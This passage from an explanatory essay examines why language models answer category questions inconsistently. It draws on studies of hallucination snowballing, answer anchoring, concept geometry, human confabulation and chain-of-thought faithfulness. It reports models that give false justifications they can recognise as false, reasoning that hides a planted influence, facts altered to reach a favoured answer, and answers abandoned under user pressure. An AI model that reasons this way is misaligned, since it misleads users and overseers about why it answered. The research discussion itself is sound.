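*ChatGPT has trouble giving an answer before explaining its reasoning*, a blog post about an early version, describes a word game in which the model had to start from "shoe", name a container for it, change that word twice and write a poem about the result. When it had to write the poem before the steps, it wrote about a shoe, although the steps then led to "parcel". The post also describes forcing ChatGPT to open with "Yes" or "No". On the trolley problem, a moral puzzle about sacrificing one person to save several, the opening word changed the argument. On other questions, the model found an interpretation that let it say much the same thing after either word.

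Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) published the first systematic study, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. They chose questions that such models should find hard to answer without intermediate steps. Both models nevertheless began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 per cent of the time. ChatGPT was right about 40 per cent of the time and GPT-4 only 17 per cent.

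Every wrong answer came with a justification. For instance, GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime and claimed that it equals 13 × 745. In a new conversation, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677. Zhang and colleagues checked all such false claims and found that ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of its own as false and GPT-4 87 per cent. They called the pattern snowballing, because an early mistake leads the model into further mistakes that it would not otherwise make.

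A general tendency to say "no" could explain the results for prime numbers, where both the wrong first answer and the right second one were "no". It could not explain the results for the other two sets, where the models first said "yes" and then rejected the facts they had given in support. So at least some of the false reasons did not come from ignorance.

Unlike these, category questions rarely need a calculation, so a model is more likely to get the first word right. A wrong first word about the olive would not force the model to invent anything, since true facts support both "yes" and "no". It would more likely lead the model to mention only the facts that support one side. An opening "Yes" to "Is an olive a vehicle?" would be riskier, because the model would have to follow it with something false or far-fetched.

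*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reports more recent evidence of snowballing in long factual answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model tested, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim rather than a supported one. In a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model made fewer unsupported claims overall. Its rate after a supported claim was 29 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the smallest model, but it rose to about 50 per cent after an unsupported claim.

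Some of this clustering could arise because false claims are more common on obscure topics. To test for a causal effect, Chakrabarti compared each model's next-word probabilities with those of a stronger model and made words less likely where the gap was unusual. This removed 35 to 74 per cent of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. The result shows that changing word choices can prevent later errors. It is weaker evidence that the smaller models already had the correct information, because the correction drew on the stronger model's knowledge.

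### Holding to an earlier answer

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether seeing its own answer makes a model less willing to change it. Gemma 3 12B first chose between two latitudes for a city, and a second prompt then asked for a final choice. In half the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx". Some prompts also included advice, supposedly from another model, that agreed or disagreed with the first answer. The experiment used 2,000 questions, each in all 36 variations.

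Across these conditions, Gemma changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when the answer was visible and 32.5 per cent of the time when it was hidden. With no advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when the answers were visible.

To test whether the model was simply copying its first answer without reconsidering the question, the researchers ran a control with an easy task, choosing the even number from a pair. They sometimes replaced the model's correct first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer in 74.5 per cent of these cases, but changed its own correct answer in only 8.8 per cent of cases where it was left in place. This shows that the model does not blindly copy an answer that is obviously wrong. The results don't show whether it copies more when a question is hard, as the ones about latitudes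 were.

In another version of the experiment, Gemma was told that the first answer came from a different model. The effect then vanished, as Gemma changed the answer in 33.2 per cent of cases when it was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden. So the effect depended on the model treating the answer as its own, not just on an answer being present in the text. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, a separate study of 19 models, also reports that models may favour their initial choices when evaluating options.

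The experiment spanned two turns of a conversation, but a typical reply gives the answer and then the reasons in a single turn. If the same tendency occurs within a turn, opening with "Yes" would make the model more confident in that answer as it writes. The tendency would also help explain why a model can stick to an answer within one conversation but give a different answer in a new one, where its earlier answer is absent.

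### Remedies and what they leave unfixed

An obvious way to keep a model from committing to an answer too early is to ask for its reasons first. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to their questions, the models answered every question about senators correctly and got no more than 10 per cent of those about prime numbers wrong. Most recent reasoning models do this by default. Kalai and colleagues give the example of counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word first, correctly finds one.

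When a model reasons before answering, a mistake in an early step can still affect the later ones. Snowballing still occurred in about 95 per cent of the cases that GPT-4 got wrong with the new prompt. Reasoning first also does not settle which sense of "fruit" to use, so one chain of thought may start from the botanical sense and another from the culinary sense, and they will reach different answers. Nor does writing the reasoning first prove that it determined the answer, since a model may already be likely to give a particular answer before it writes any reasons.

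Taking a majority vote over repeated runs reduces the inconsistency caused by random sampling. If the model answers "yes" with a probability of 0.7 on each run, the majority of five runs will be "yes" 84 per cent of the time, and two such votes will disagree 27 per cent of the time. With 21 runs per vote, disagreement falls to about 5 per cent. But if the probability of "yes" is 0.51, two votes of 21 runs will still disagree about half the time. Voting also makes wrong answers more consistent if the model favours them. Polling several different models may add less than it seems to, because their preferences appear much alike in the census.

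Kalai and colleagues tested a related method in which a model answers twice and declines to answer if the two replies conflict. It reduced both errors and right answers in all four models they tried, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the olive example, if the user means the botanical sense and the model says "yes" with probability 0.7, both replies will be right 49 per cent of the time and both wrong 9 per cent of the time. The model will decline the remaining 42 per cent of the time. Errors therefore fall from 30 to 9 per cent, but right answers also fall, from 70 to 49 per cent.

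The other methods do not resolve the ambiguity of "fruit", so a user may do better by naming the standard in the question, or by asking the model to name the one it applied. "Botanically, yes, though most cooks would say no" gives the reader both answers and the reason they differ. This works less well for the culinary sense alone, which has no exact boundary. The model could also name a standard it did not use, or apply the right one badly. Naming a standard helps little with a clear error, such as calling an olive a vehicle, because every ordinary standard for vehicles excludes olives.

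## Evidence that separates the three explanations of inconsistency

A model may change its answer about whether an olive is a fruit because the category is unclear, because the model lacks a stable concept of fruit, or because it contains information that its answers don't reflect. One pair of conflicting answers fits all three explanations, but they predict different answers to other questions and different results when researchers examine the model's internals.

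If unclear categories cause the inconsistency, models should be inconsistent on the same items as people and should rarely misclassify clear items such as a peach or a bicycle. If models lack the concepts, they should also make mistakes about clear items and contradict themselves on linked questions. If training and decoding distort the output, researchers should be able to recover the right answer from the model's internal activity or with a better prompt.

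| Evidence | Unclear categories | Missing concepts | Distorted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline items | Answers vary about as much as people's | Answers vary, but not on the same items as people's | Answers vary with the wording and settings |
| Clear items | Almost no errors | Errors that survive a better prompt | Errors that a better prompt removes |
| Linked questions | Contradictions only where people also contradict themselves | Contradictions even about clear items | Contradictions that a better prompt removes |
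| Inside the model | Intermediate values for borderline items | Little usable information about membership | The right answer is present but unused |

These tests can mislead, because a better prompt may supply a definition that the model lacked, and a program trained to read a model's internal activity may learn the categories from its own training examples. Different explanations may also be right for different questions. Unclear categories cannot be the whole explanation, because models also make mistakes about implausible members, such as counting "words" as vehicles. The gains from asking for reasons first suggest that some errors are recoverable.

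### Broad categories and typicality

The numbers inside a model can show whether it groups things as people do. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, took 1,049 items in 34 categories from three classic experiments, including McCloskey and Glucksberg's. They extracted each item's embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word inside a model, from more than 40 models. A standard program then sorted the embeddings by similarity alone into as many groups as there were human categories.

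The researchers scored the match with adjusted mutual information, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match. Every model beat chance. The average score was about 0.45 for embeddings from the input layer and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. Word2vec, an older method that learns one embedding per word from the words that appear near it, did about as well. A model can therefore group words into rough categories using little more than statistics about which words occur together.

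Most models' embeddings, however, reflected typicality only weakly. If embeddings reflect typicality, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models, the correlation between people's typicality ratings and an item's similarity to its category name was below 0.2, although BERT reached 0.38.

These correlations come from the input layer, which represents each word without context, so "bat" has a single embedding for both of its meanings. They may therefore reveal little about how a model handles a whole question. Shani and colleagues also placed each word in the sentence "This is a …" and examined the later layers. In the layers that best grouped the items, the match with typicality was even weaker than in the input layer. This test only partly resolves the problem, because "This is an olive" provides very little context and doesn't mention fruit.

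A more serious problem is that similarity between two embeddings is not a judgement about typicality. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Heyman and Heyman (2024) found ChatGPT's typicality ratings comparable to human participants' ratings, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.64. A model can apparently give reasonable ratings even if a simple comparison of embeddings does not reveal them.

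In August 2026, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated the analysis with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks down a model's internal numbers into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can often tell what a single feature responds to, so the features might reveal human-like categories more clearly than the raw numbers do. The similarity of two words was

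similarity = features active for both words / features active for either word

If "robin" activated 40 features and "bird" 50, with 30 in common, the similarity would be 30/60 = 0.5.

This measure was no better than the ordinary one at recovering the categories, and for most of them its correlation with typicality was close to zero. The main results come from Gemma 3 270M, a very small model by current standards, and the measure ignores how strongly each feature is active. In a second experiment, Bolik and colleagues found that adding adjectives to a noun, as in "yellow shovel", switched off some of the features that the noun activated on its own. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the overlap between features seems a poor guide to how people think about concepts.

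The match on broad categories is evidence against the view that models lack information about those categories. The mismatch on typicality is weak evidence against the view that models are inconsistent exactly where people are unsure. People's doubts follow typicality fairly closely, but both studies measured embeddings, not answers.

### Hierarchies inside the network

Other researchers have looked for the links between narrower and broader categories. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its internal numbers. They prove that hierarchies should then produce right angles. The vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a refinement r, which is perpendicular to it:

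v(bird) = v(animal) + r, where v(animal) · r = 0

Changing r could turn a bird into a fish without making it any less of an animal. Park and colleagues estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts in Gemma and Llama 3, and report that these vectors fit the theory. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that their method works only for concepts whose names are a single token, so it cannot represent Babe Ruth as a baseball player.

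Right angles are also easy to find by chance. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, objects that the same geometry appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. Gemma 2B represents each token with 2,048 numbers, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions are usually within a few degrees of perpendicular.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simpler account of the geometry's origin. Words that are close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to appear near each other in text. Nava and Wyart prove that if this tendency weakens steadily with distance in the hierarchy, the main directions in word2vec's embeddings separate broad branches first, such as plants and animals, and then finer ones, such as birds and fish. They found this pattern in word2vec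 and in Gemma 2B. A model can therefore develop this geometry without a special mechanism for categories, although it might still use the geometry to answer questions.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) instead describes concepts by their attributes. Each attribute, such as being able to fly, corresponds to a direction with a cutoff, and items beyond the cutoff have the attribute. A concept falls under a broader one to the extent that it has the broader concept's prominent attributes. Xiong used this rule to predict WordNet's links between concepts from the embeddings of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For animals, the best F1 score, which penalises both missed and false links, was 77 out of 100, compared with 47 for a random baseline on the same model.

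GPT-4o chose the attributes and labelled which items had them, so the method partly depends on another language model's knowledge. The links came from WordNet, and the method did not use them to make its predictions.

These findings make it harder to argue that models have no information about which categories contain which. They do not show that models use this information, because none of this work on geometry compared the internal structure with a model's yes or no answers. The distortion view needs evidence that a model can have the right information and still answer wrongly.

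### Passing on a property from birds to robins

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, combined questions with changes to a model's internal activity. They told four small open models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, that the members of a category had an invented property, then asked whether something else had it. For example, they asked whether robins are "daxable" if birds are. No text contains the answer, so the models had to rely on the relation between the two things.

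The questions covered 44 superordinate categories. In half of the questions, the second thing belonged to the category. The researchers chose the non-members so that some resembled the category and others did not. A bee, for instance, is much more similar to a bird than a cabinet is.

The models answered between 79 and 90 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were also more likely to say yes when the item resembled the category, whether or not it belonged to it. Resemblance also influences people's judgements. In a 1998 study by the psychologist Steven Sloman, people were more willing to accept that a property of birds applied to robins than that it applied to penguins, although they agreed that penguins are birds.

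The researchers then looked for a part of the internal activity that works like a switch for "B is a kind of A". To test a candidate, they copied that part of the activity from one question into another. If the first question was about birds and robins and the second about birds and orchids, the copy should change the second answer from no to yes. When they measured similarity by people's judgements, copying had the expected effect in 80 to 85 per cent of cases on a mixed set of questions. On questions where similarity and membership suggested opposite answers, this fell to between 63 and 67 per cent. With a similarity measure derived from text, the drop was only 3 to 5 percentage points.

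So these models had information about membership that affected their answers, which is evidence against the strongest form of the missing-concept view. But they did not keep membership separate from resemblance. Such a model should be least reliable about atypical members and about non-members that resemble members. People also tend to waver on atypical items, so this unreliability could easily be mistaken for evidence of unclear categories, even when the item, like the penguin, is not a borderline case.

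### Errors that people share

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested 46 models and 142 people on the same problems about everyday causes and effects. The study also examined the models' internal activity, though its problems are not category questions. In one of the 433 problems, soup is on a table and Ali turns on the stove. The reader has to choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder.

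People chose the intended answer only 71 per cent of the time, and models tended to fail on the same kinds of problem. For Gemma 4 12B, the model that best matched people, the correlation across types of problem was 0.89. Irrelevant details had large effects. When coffee was on the table, 79 per cent of people said that it would get colder, compared with fewer than 1 per cent when it was stew.

To find out whether people were guessing, Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group of 70 people and later asked each person again the questions they had got wrong. Accuracy in the two rounds correlated at 0.60. They also report that a wrong first answer made a wrong second answer 3.84 times as likely. The comparison is unclear, because the procedure they describe repeats only the questions people had got wrong.

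After the second attempt, the participants wrote a short justification of their answer. Studdiford and Lupyan cite the justifications of wrong answers as further evidence that participants had not been guessing. But the instructions asked for a justification, and someone who had guessed could also have thought of one.

Some of the answers may not be mistakes. Nearly everyone says that the stew gets warmer, but they may be assuming that Ali turned on the stove to heat it. They would then be answering a slightly different question, as a cook and a botanist do when they disagree about an olive.

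The researchers also examined the models' attention heads, components that carry information between words. They changed details that matter to the answer, such as replacing "North" with "South", and details that don't, such as replacing a painting with a mountain. Some heads responded more to the first kind of change and some to the second. Switching off the heads that responded more to irrelevant details made the models behave much less like people. Switching off the heads that responded more to relevant details had less effect than switching off heads at random.

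The models therefore represented the relations that mattered, but their human-like answers depended mainly on the particular objects in the problem. This favours the view that models have knowledge they don't fully use. It does not show that post-training or decoding causes the errors, because a model could learn to rely on such details from text alone. The errors are also avoidable, since GPT-5.2 got 87 per cent of the problems right and DeepSeek-R1 got 90 per cent, both well above the human average.

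### Narrow categories in Italian

Pedrotti and colleagues studied a lower level of the hierarchy. They asked 365 Italian speakers to list types of 187 everyday things, such as dogs and drinking glasses, and gave eight open models the same task. The best model's top five examples matched only 24 per cent of people's.

Models and people can give different examples of a category and still share the same concept. For dogs, Mistral NeMo named the beagle and the husky where people named the dachshund and the chihuahua, and all four are dogs. The models' invented examples are better evidence of a problem. On average, about a third of the models' examples did not appear in a large collection of Italian text. These included a geranium "with rosemary leaves", a name that seems to be based on the form of real plant names rather than on much knowledge of plants.

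In another test, the researchers gave the models lists of examples that people had given and measured which category name was most probable after "are types of". The models picked the right everyday category, such as "dog", 84 to 98 per cent of the time from 187 options, but the right superordinate category, such as "animal", only 38 to 64 per cent of the time, although there were just 12 options.

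A lack of superordinate concepts is only one possible explanation for this result. The examples often contain the name of the everyday category, as "Christmas fir" contains "fir". A writer who has just listed several breeds of dog is also more likely to call them types of dog than types of animal, so the test may reflect habits of speech. The 12 options included both furniture and furnishings, which overlap. The models did poorly on furnishings but almost perfectly on animals and vehicles, so unclear categories may have caused some of the errors.

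A third test asked which of two examples was more typical. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with people on 70 per cent of pairs when one example came to people's minds much more readily, and on 59 per cent when the difference was small. This also fits the view that models are less reliable where people's preferences are weaker. Some of the low scores may reflect limited training on Italian text. When Shani and colleagues translated their items into Italian and three other languages, larger models matched the human categories better. They attribute this to the shortage of training text in those languages.

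### An experiment on the same items

None of these studies tests all three sets of predictions on the same items. An experiment that did so could use 300 questions about superordinate categories: 100 about clear members, 100 about clear non-members and 100 about borderline cases. People would answer each question twice, a few weeks apart. A model with downloadable weights would answer each one 20 times in separate conversations, in its plain form and then with the intended sense named, the options reversed, or the reasons requested first. It would also answer linked questions, such as whether an olive develops from a flower.

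For each plain question, let m be the share of "yes" answers from the model and h the share from people. Two of the model's answers disagree with probability 2m(1 − m), and two people's answers disagree with probability 2h(1 − h). If unclear categories explain the inconsistency, these probabilities should rise and fall together across items, and both should be close to zero for clear items.

Errors on clear items would help separate the other two explanations. Suppose the model usually got 20 of the 200 clear questions wrong. The researchers could train a classifier to detect category membership from the model's internal activity, using categories outside the test so that it could not memorise the answers. If the classifier got 18 of those 20 questions right, and a better prompt corrected most of the errors, the model probably had the knowledge but was not using it. If the classifier did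 no better than chance, and the same errors persisted under every prompt and carried over to linked questions, a missing concept would be more likely. Another method might still find information that the classifier missed.

The researchers could then copy internal activity from correctly answered questions, as in the experiment with robins, to see whether the information can change an answer. Repeating the whole test on a version of the model from before post-training would help show where the errors arose.

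Borderline items need a different test for distortion, because they have no single right answer. Suppose people split evenly on whether an olive is a fruit in the culinary sense, and the model says yes in all 20 conversations. The model is consistent, but its answers don't reflect the disagreement among people. If its answers were evenly split before post-training, post-training would be the likely cause of the distortion.

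## The case that stated reasons are invented after the answer

When a model answers "yes" about the olive in one conversation and "no" in the next, it gives a reason both times. On one view, these reasons often have little to do with what caused the answer, and the model writes them afterwards to fit it. The case for this view starts with experiments in which people do much the same.

### People who misreport their reasons

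Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a fake consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

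In another of their experiments, which is closer to a category question, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and later had to name members of various categories, such as detergents. Students who had memorised "ocean-moon" were expected to say "Tide" more often. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the intended word rose on average from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all of the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

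Those statements may well have been true. Some may also have been the real reasons for the students' answers, since about half of those who gave the intended word would presumably have given it without the cue. But the cue clearly influenced the other half, and hardly anyone mentioned it.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for a reason judge what would be a plausible cause, rather than remembering how they decided. In one test, 152 students read an extract from a novel, and some versions left out a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, but 86 per cent of those who read the passage said it had increased the impact. Students whose version lacked the passage predicted almost the same effect, so an outsider could have guessed most of what the readers reported about their own reactions.

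On this account, people can be right about their reasons when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people misreport their reasons in everyday life.

A philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), objects that the stocking experiment tested the wrong thing. Position was a cause of the decision process, and people can be unaware of that cause while being aware of the process itself. For instance, someone might have found the last pair smoother because of where it lay, and chosen it for its smoothness. Smoothness would then be an incomplete reason for the choice, but not an invented one.

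### Defending a choice that someone else made

The stocking experiment shows that position influenced the group, but not which individuals it influenced. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that could detect invented reasons in individuals. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it.

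People noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Including all later signs of detection raised the figure to at most 26 per cent. Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as the explanations of real ones. Some people cited a feature that only the rejected face had, which could not have been the reason for their original choice. Others seemed to describe the face they had originally chosen, for example by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the swapped photograph.

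Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. They also mention a radical interpretation, that people may normally invent their reasons even when they explain choices they really made. The similarity between the two sets of explanations shows that a listener can't tell a genuine reason from an invented one by how it sounds, but it doesn't establish the radical interpretation.

People may also notice more swaps than the term "choice blindness" suggests. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version of the experiment in which 41 people each saw eight swapped photographs. Participants reported 56 per cent of the swaps at the time, and the total rose to 92 per cent when they identified more after the researchers revealed the trick. Their pupils also widened more at swaps they had not reported than at photographs they had chosen,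 a sign of surprise.

Ten of the 41 participants never reported a swap during the experiment. Afterwards all ten said they had noticed, and eight said they had given reasons for the photograph on the screen anyway. Most had assumed the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. Their justifications were still invented, but they knew the choice wasn't theirs. These participants had five seconds to look at each photograph and saw no card trick, so more people in the original experiment may really have been fooled.

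An earlier study points the same way. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate faces on a ten-point scale and later showed them some of their ratings shifted by three points. People missed about 41 per cent of the changes. But when they were then asked to recall their original ratings, they gave the altered figure in only 3 per cent of trials.

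The experiments show that people can explain a choice fluently and confidently even when the explanation has nothing to do with its cause. A fluent, confident explanation from a language model therefore doesn't prove what caused its answer either. Models also learn to explain themselves from human writing, which presumably includes many such rationalisations. But the experiments don't show that models invent reasons by the same process or equally often. A person who accepts the wrong photograph may be unsure, forgetful or polite, whereas a model usually has its earlier answer in its input. Only experiments on models can show how often their reasons are invented.

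### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried choice blindness on 15 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model read 200 pairs of replies from an AI assistant, chose the better reply in each pair and explained why. The next message took one of three forms:

- **Misattribution:** it calmly stated that the model had preferred the reply it had in fact rejected.
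- **Pressure:** it named the model's real choice, but said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider.
- **Control:** it named the real choice and applied no pressure.

Nine of the 15 models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5 per cent of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33 per cent. Pressure was much more effective. Among the 13 models that received the correct version of the pressure message, the median model gave up its choice 91.4 per cent of the time.

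When a model did accept a false statement about its earlier choice, it could contradict itself. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 rejected one reply as unhelpful and repetitive. When told that it had preferred this reply, it praised the same text for directly addressing the user's request. It caught nearly all of the other false statements in the pilot.

Most models may have caught the false statement by rereading their own explanation. Wu therefore repeated the test with models that had given only a bare choice, such as "B", in the first turn. Acceptance of the false statement rose significantly in four of the 15 models. For DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent, even though its choice was still in the conversation. Six models continued to catch almost every false statement. Wu concludes that some models detect false statements by matching text, without monitoring their own preferences.

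In a parallel test by Wu, 50 people failed to report 91 per cent of swaps when they compared replies of the same sort. Most models did far better, but the comparison favours them because they had the whole conversation available, while the people could no longer see the reply they had chosen.

These were judgements of quality, not category questions. If the results carry over, most models that had just called an olive a fruit would object if a user claimed they had said "vegetable", but many would switch if the user said "vegetable" was the better answer. The switch could be an honest change of mind, since the model might find merit in the other answer after reconsidering it. However, Wu's message gave no argument for the other reply, so a new justification that didn't mention the user's opinion would leave out the most obvious cause of the switch.

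### Reasons that omit a planted influence

Researchers had already tested earlier models for such omissions. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, planted a known influence in the prompt and checked whether the model's chain of thought mentioned it. In one version, every worked example before the question listed its correct answer first. This drew models towards the first option, a position effect like the one with the stockings, but their reasoning supported that option on other grounds.

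*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) found that models that hide an influence often fail to write a coherent argument for their answer. The paper distinguishes rationalised reasoning, which argues smoothly for the biased answer, from inconsistent reasoning, which heads towards the correct answer and then abruptly gives the biased one. In one example, a model observed that a refrigerator looked more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was "indeed closer".

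Most of the tests used models that can read images, with questions such as which of two objects is nearer the camera. Inconsistent reasoning was more common when the planted cue pointed to the wrong answer. Such reasoning is a poor justification, but it lets a careful reader see that something has gone wrong, which a rationalised argument does not.

Models mentioned some influences much more often than others. Those trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering often acknowledged using an explicit hint, while other models hardly ever did. In text-only tests, however, even the reasoning models rarely mentioned that the correct answer was always listed first in the examples.

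In one test, the models had to classify birds in photographs as water birds or land birds, and some photographs showed water birds on land or land birds by water. The background influenced the answers, and all the models acknowledged this at significant rates. In a similar test, the models had to say whether a person was blond. The person's gender influenced the answers, but no model acknowledged this.

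Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models tend to mention an influence when relying on it seems reasonable. A bird's surroundings are a sensible clue to its type, unlike the order of the options. This resembles the claim that people report plausible causes, although the researchers say they have no theory to explain the pattern. If the pattern holds for other categories, a model would mention an olive's seed but not the order of "fruit" and "vegetable" in the question, even if the order had decided the answer.

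An explanation that omits a cue may still give reasons that influenced the answer. The cue could have tipped a close decision in which the seed also mattered, and the explanation would then be incomplete but not wholly invented.

### Justifying the same answer to opposite questions

Planted cues are artificial, so they don't show whether models also invent reasons when answering ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for invented reasons without planting cues. They asked models questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and, in separate conversations, "Is Y bigger than X?". Exactly one of these questions should get a "yes".

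Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked to compare the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it compared their latitudes and correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered "no" in 126 of 200. Many of these incorrect replies included the argument that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

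The full test used 4,834 pairs of questions about places, people, books, films, songs and news articles. Models reasoned step by step and answered each question ten times, giving 20 responses per pair. A pair counted as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Across all questions of the same type, such as which of two books is shorter, the model's answers leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 percentage points from an even split.
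3. The question with the lower accuracy was one whose correct answer went against that lean.

The first condition is equivalent to giving the same answer in at least 15 of the 20 responses. Suppose that the model says "yes" a times to the question whose answer is yes and b times to the one whose answer is no. If every response is a yes or a no, its accuracies are a/10 and 1 − b/10, so

difference in accuracy = a/10 − (1 − b/10) = (a + b)/10 − 1

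This reaches 0.5 when a + b is 15. The same calculation works for a model that mostly says "no".

The rates for a selection of the models were:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 1.84 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of thinking | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
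| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04 |

The lowest figure represents two pairs, and is low partly because this version often declined to answer. It gave at least one response without a clear yes or no to 27 per cent of the questions, compared with 6.5 per cent for the version that could think for longer. The longer-thinking version sometimes made up facts to reach an answer where the other had declined. These models all date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

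Earlier versions of the paper gave much higher rates, from 3.2 to 19.6 per cent. Arcuschin and colleagues attribute the fall to better removal of ambiguous questions through five rounds of checking by hand. They estimate that about 2 per cent of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous. This is higher than the best models' unfaithfulness rates, so ambiguity could be involved in many of those models' few failures.

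In one such case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually said that the city of Mérida was smaller than Pavlohrad, and also that Pavlohrad was smaller than Mérida. Sources put Mérida's area at either 27 or 59 square kilometres, depending on where they draw the boundary. This ambiguity makes either answer defensible, but it doesn't explain why the model cited a smaller area more often when that supported a "yes".

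### A lean towards "yes" or "no"

Arcuschin and colleagues propose that the model leans towards "yes" or "no" before it considers the facts, then reasons its way to that answer. In every type of question they used, half of the correct answers were "yes" and half were "no", so an unbiased model should give each about equally often. Many models favoured one answer for particular types of question.

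Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers about US postal codes show how a model can reach a favoured answer by contradicting itself. When asked whether 94531 is west of 95148, it sometimes answered "yes" and claimed that the codes increase from west to east, so the lower number must be further west. When the question swapped the two codes, it sometimes answered "yes" again, this time claiming that the codes increase from east to west.

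The models changed their facts more often than their arguments. Among the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, a median of 52 per cent of those pairs involved only altered facts. In a median of 18 per cent, the model kept the same facts but reasoned differently about them.

Post-training doesn't seem to be the only cause of the lean. Llama 3.1 70B, which was trained only to predict text, had a rate of 3.25 per cent, compared with 2.09 per cent for the related assistant Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The researchers also found signs of the lean inside Llama 3.3 70B Instruct before it began to reason, but they call their evidence for the explanation preliminary.

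### A parallel pair about fruit

None of these questions was about categories. The nearest equivalent would compare how typical two members are, because reversing the comparison should reverse the answer. Rosch and Mervis's ranking puts the olive below the lemon, so these questions have clear answers:

- "Is an olive a more typical fruit than a lemon?" (no)
- "Is a lemon a more typical fruit than an olive?" (yes)

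Suppose a model answers "yes" to the olive question in eight of ten responses, explaining that people eat olives whole, as they do most fruits, but rarely eat a whole lemon. It answers "yes" to the lemon question all ten times, explaining that lemons are juicy and closely related to oranges. Its accuracy is 20 per cent on the first question and 100 per cent on the second, a difference of 80 points. If 60 per cent of its answers to all such questions are "yes", it leans towards "yes" by 10 points. The correct answer to the olive question is "no", which goes against that lean, so the pair would count as unfaithful.

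This example is an inference about how models would behave. The study deliberately used fairly obscure places, people and works, and a model knows far more about lemons. But category questions might make invented reasons harder to spot. Every fact in the example is true, and the model reaches a "yes" both times by changing which facts it treats as important. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that unfaithfulness is harder to detect when a question has several valid arguments.

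The method works less well for questions about category membership. A model may answer "no" to both "Is an olive a fruit rather than a vegetable?" and its reverse because it classes an olive as neither. It may answer "yes" to both because it used the botanical sense for the first question and the culinary sense for the second. An ambiguity filter would rightly discard the pair.

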